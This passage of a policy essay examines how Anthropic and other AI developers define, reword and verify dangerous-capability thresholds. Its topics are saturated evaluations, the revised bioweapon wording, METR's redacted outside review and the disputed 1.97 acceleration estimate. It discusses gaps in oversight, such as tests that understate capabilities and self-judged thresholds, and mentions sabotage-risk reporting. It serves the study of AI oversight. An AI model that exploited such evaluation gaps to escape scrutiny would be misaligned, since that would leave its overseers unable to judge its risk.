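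A test can also become too easy. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's clearest evaluations have "saturated", meaning that models score so well that further gains no longer show. The company then has to rely more on judgement. In early 2026, Anthropic concluded that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low for Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. Anthropic's finding about the model's ability rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

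A test that understates a model's capabilities does not make the model any less hazardous. The label on the TEA1 radio cipher erred in the other direction, by overstating the cipher's strength, but in both cases people rely on a wrong figure.

### Changing the words

In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. According to The Next Web, the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. In a later risk report, Anthropic accepts that its models may give such attackers significant help, but concludes that the models do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, they might well have met it.

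Anthropic said it revised the definition to track the danger it is worried about more closely, and the new definition may do that. A model that saves an expert a week of reading is a smaller problem than one that replaces the expert. Anthropic also still uses "significantly help" as the threshold for known weapons and applies its filters at that threshold. But the revision did not make any model safer, and an outsider can't easily tell a better definition from a more convenient one when the company already knows roughly what its models can do.

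A firm can also choose how to interpret wording it has already published. The February 2026 version of the policy referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers took this to mean doubling how much researchers get done, and others doubling the speed at which models improve. In April Anthropic said it had meant the speed at which models improve, which is probably harder to double because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for the same chips. Anthropic said the clarification did not significantly change the policy.

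### Margins and the burden of proof

Developers know their tests are imprecise and have tried several ways to allow for this. Anthropic's first policy included a safety margin, a "6x scaling buffer", meant to show that a model was at least a sixfold increase in scale away from danger. In 2024 the company admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to show this and that its methods could not predict the margin with confidence, so it used rough predictions instead. By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the company to determine only whether a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

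If the largest training runs grow 4.5-fold a year and developers get six times as much from each operation every year, effective scale grows 27-fold a year. Even a well-measured sixfold margin would then last only about six and a half months. Anthropic had just lengthened the interval between its evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter interval led to rushed work. If progress were twice as fast, the margin would be gone in a little over three months, about halfway to the next evaluation.

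Google DeepMind (2024) planned to run early warning tests often enough to detect that a model was approaching a critical capability level before it got there. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it also applies safeguards before a model reaches such a level. In April 2026, it added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. Early warnings give a developer time to prepare, but a warning test can miss an ability for the same reasons as any other test.

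Developers can also treat a threshold as met when they cannot rule out that a model has reached it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of results. Anthropic did something similar with an earlier threshold for AI research. It judged that Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but found this increasingly hard to establish, so it published a report on the model's sabotage risk.

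If safeguards apply only after a test proves that a model has a dangerous capability, the developer gains from a test that finds nothing. Requiring safeguards until the developer has ruled the capability out means it needs a test good enough to convince people. BIS's presumption for chip foundries shifts the burden of proof in the same way. The drawback is that harmless models will also get safeguards, which may block legitimate work by biologists and security researchers.

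### Who checks the answer

Outside review addresses the conflict of interest most directly, but the terms of the review matter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR using only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Readers may still wonder whether a harsher review would have been published.

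METR got much more access for its next study. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the arrangement, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Anthropic supplied internal training data and test scores for unreleased models and let METR question its researchers. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models. It controlled its own conclusions and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers.

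Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only when a risk report covers a model that has crossed the AI-research threshold and the report is too heavily redacted for readers to judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether both conditions hold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at other times. Reviewers need the Trust's approval and must not have a financial interest in Anthropic.

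### Anthropic's AI-research threshold

Anthropic can meet this threshold in two ways. The first is if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five. The second is if AI progress speeds up dramatically. For this second route, the company must "observe or expect" twice the normal rate of improvement in its models' overall abilities, automated research must plausibly account for much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

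Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. In the policy's example, developers normally use three times as much computing each year and get three times as much from each unit of it, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, the yearly gain would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Anthropic compares current progress both with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

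Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces how the company's position changed during 2026:

| Date | What was published |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report puts the acceleration at less than a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | Anthropic warns investors that it may not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | Anthropic adds that this has already happened in the past |
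| 5 November | METR publishes its assessment and its review of the August report |
| 9 November | Anthropic says its new model, Mythos 5.2, does not meet the threshold, but that this is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic tells investors that it has met the threshold |

METR found that the public August report had understated the acceleration. Using figures from the private version, it calculated that one early indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In the policy's example, that would mean a 76-fold gain in a year, compared with 81-fold at a factor of 2. Anthropic told the public that the factor was below 2. According to Brinsa, its private central estimate was just under 2, and the company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote in the private report that a true figure above 2 was "plausible".

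A factor of 1.97 is 1.5 per cent below the threshold of 2, about the same margin as the H20's. But Nvidia could calculate the H20's score exactly, while 1.97 is an estimate with a wide range of error. METR later judged that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3. With so much uncertainty, "less than 2" and "about 2" describe the same evidence, but a reader would draw very different conclusions from them.

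People at METR interpreted the evidence differently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought by November that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it.

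Anthropic based its announcement of 10 November on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. There is good reason to allow this, because a threshold that depends only on observation would always take effect late. By the time test scores show that progress has sped up, the research behind those scores is finished, and new security measures take time to build.

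The drawback is that outsiders can't check the forecast. The announcement does not name the future models or give the expected speed-up, and METR could not share some of the evidence, including forecasts for future models. In this case the company used its discretion to declare that it had crossed the line, which is less suspicious than declaring that it had not, although a company about to sell shares may have a reason to tell investors that its research is speeding up. The same wording would let a more reluctant developer forecast a slowdown and declare that it had not crossed the line.

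Crossing the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. It plans ambitious security research, systematic checks of its models' behaviour, and complete records of important development work, which AI will search for threats. It is unclear whether outside review is now required as well, because that depends on whether a particular model has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic has decided that its newest released model has not.

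### How much should stay fixed

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the first version of the policy, in 2023, committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. It now separates its own plans from stricter measures it recommends to the whole industry and "cannot commit to following" alone. It argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. It still promises to delay if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained.

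In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who works at Anthropic but was giving a personal view, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had said it might do so if others did not make similar commitments. The fixed three-month testing interval produced worse tests, which also favours some flexibility.

Critics, including Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, answer that many people had based important decisions on the old promises. Mowshowitz describes flexibility as the new version's basic principle and reports that some outsiders now consider such commitments worthless. Anthropic published nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last six months of that period. A developer that can change a promise this easily gives competitors little reason to make the same one, which weakens the industry-wide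 restraint that Anthropic wants.

The argument about competitors supports flexibility only in how a developer responds to a dangerous model, because whether the model is dangerous does not depend on what anyone else is building. A developer could therefore settle the wording of a threshold, the test and the pass mark before it tests a model, and apply any revision only to later models. If it finds a serious mistake in the definition during testing, it can publish the result under both versions. Under this approach, Anthropic would have had to state whether its models met the old wording of the weapons threshold as well as the new.
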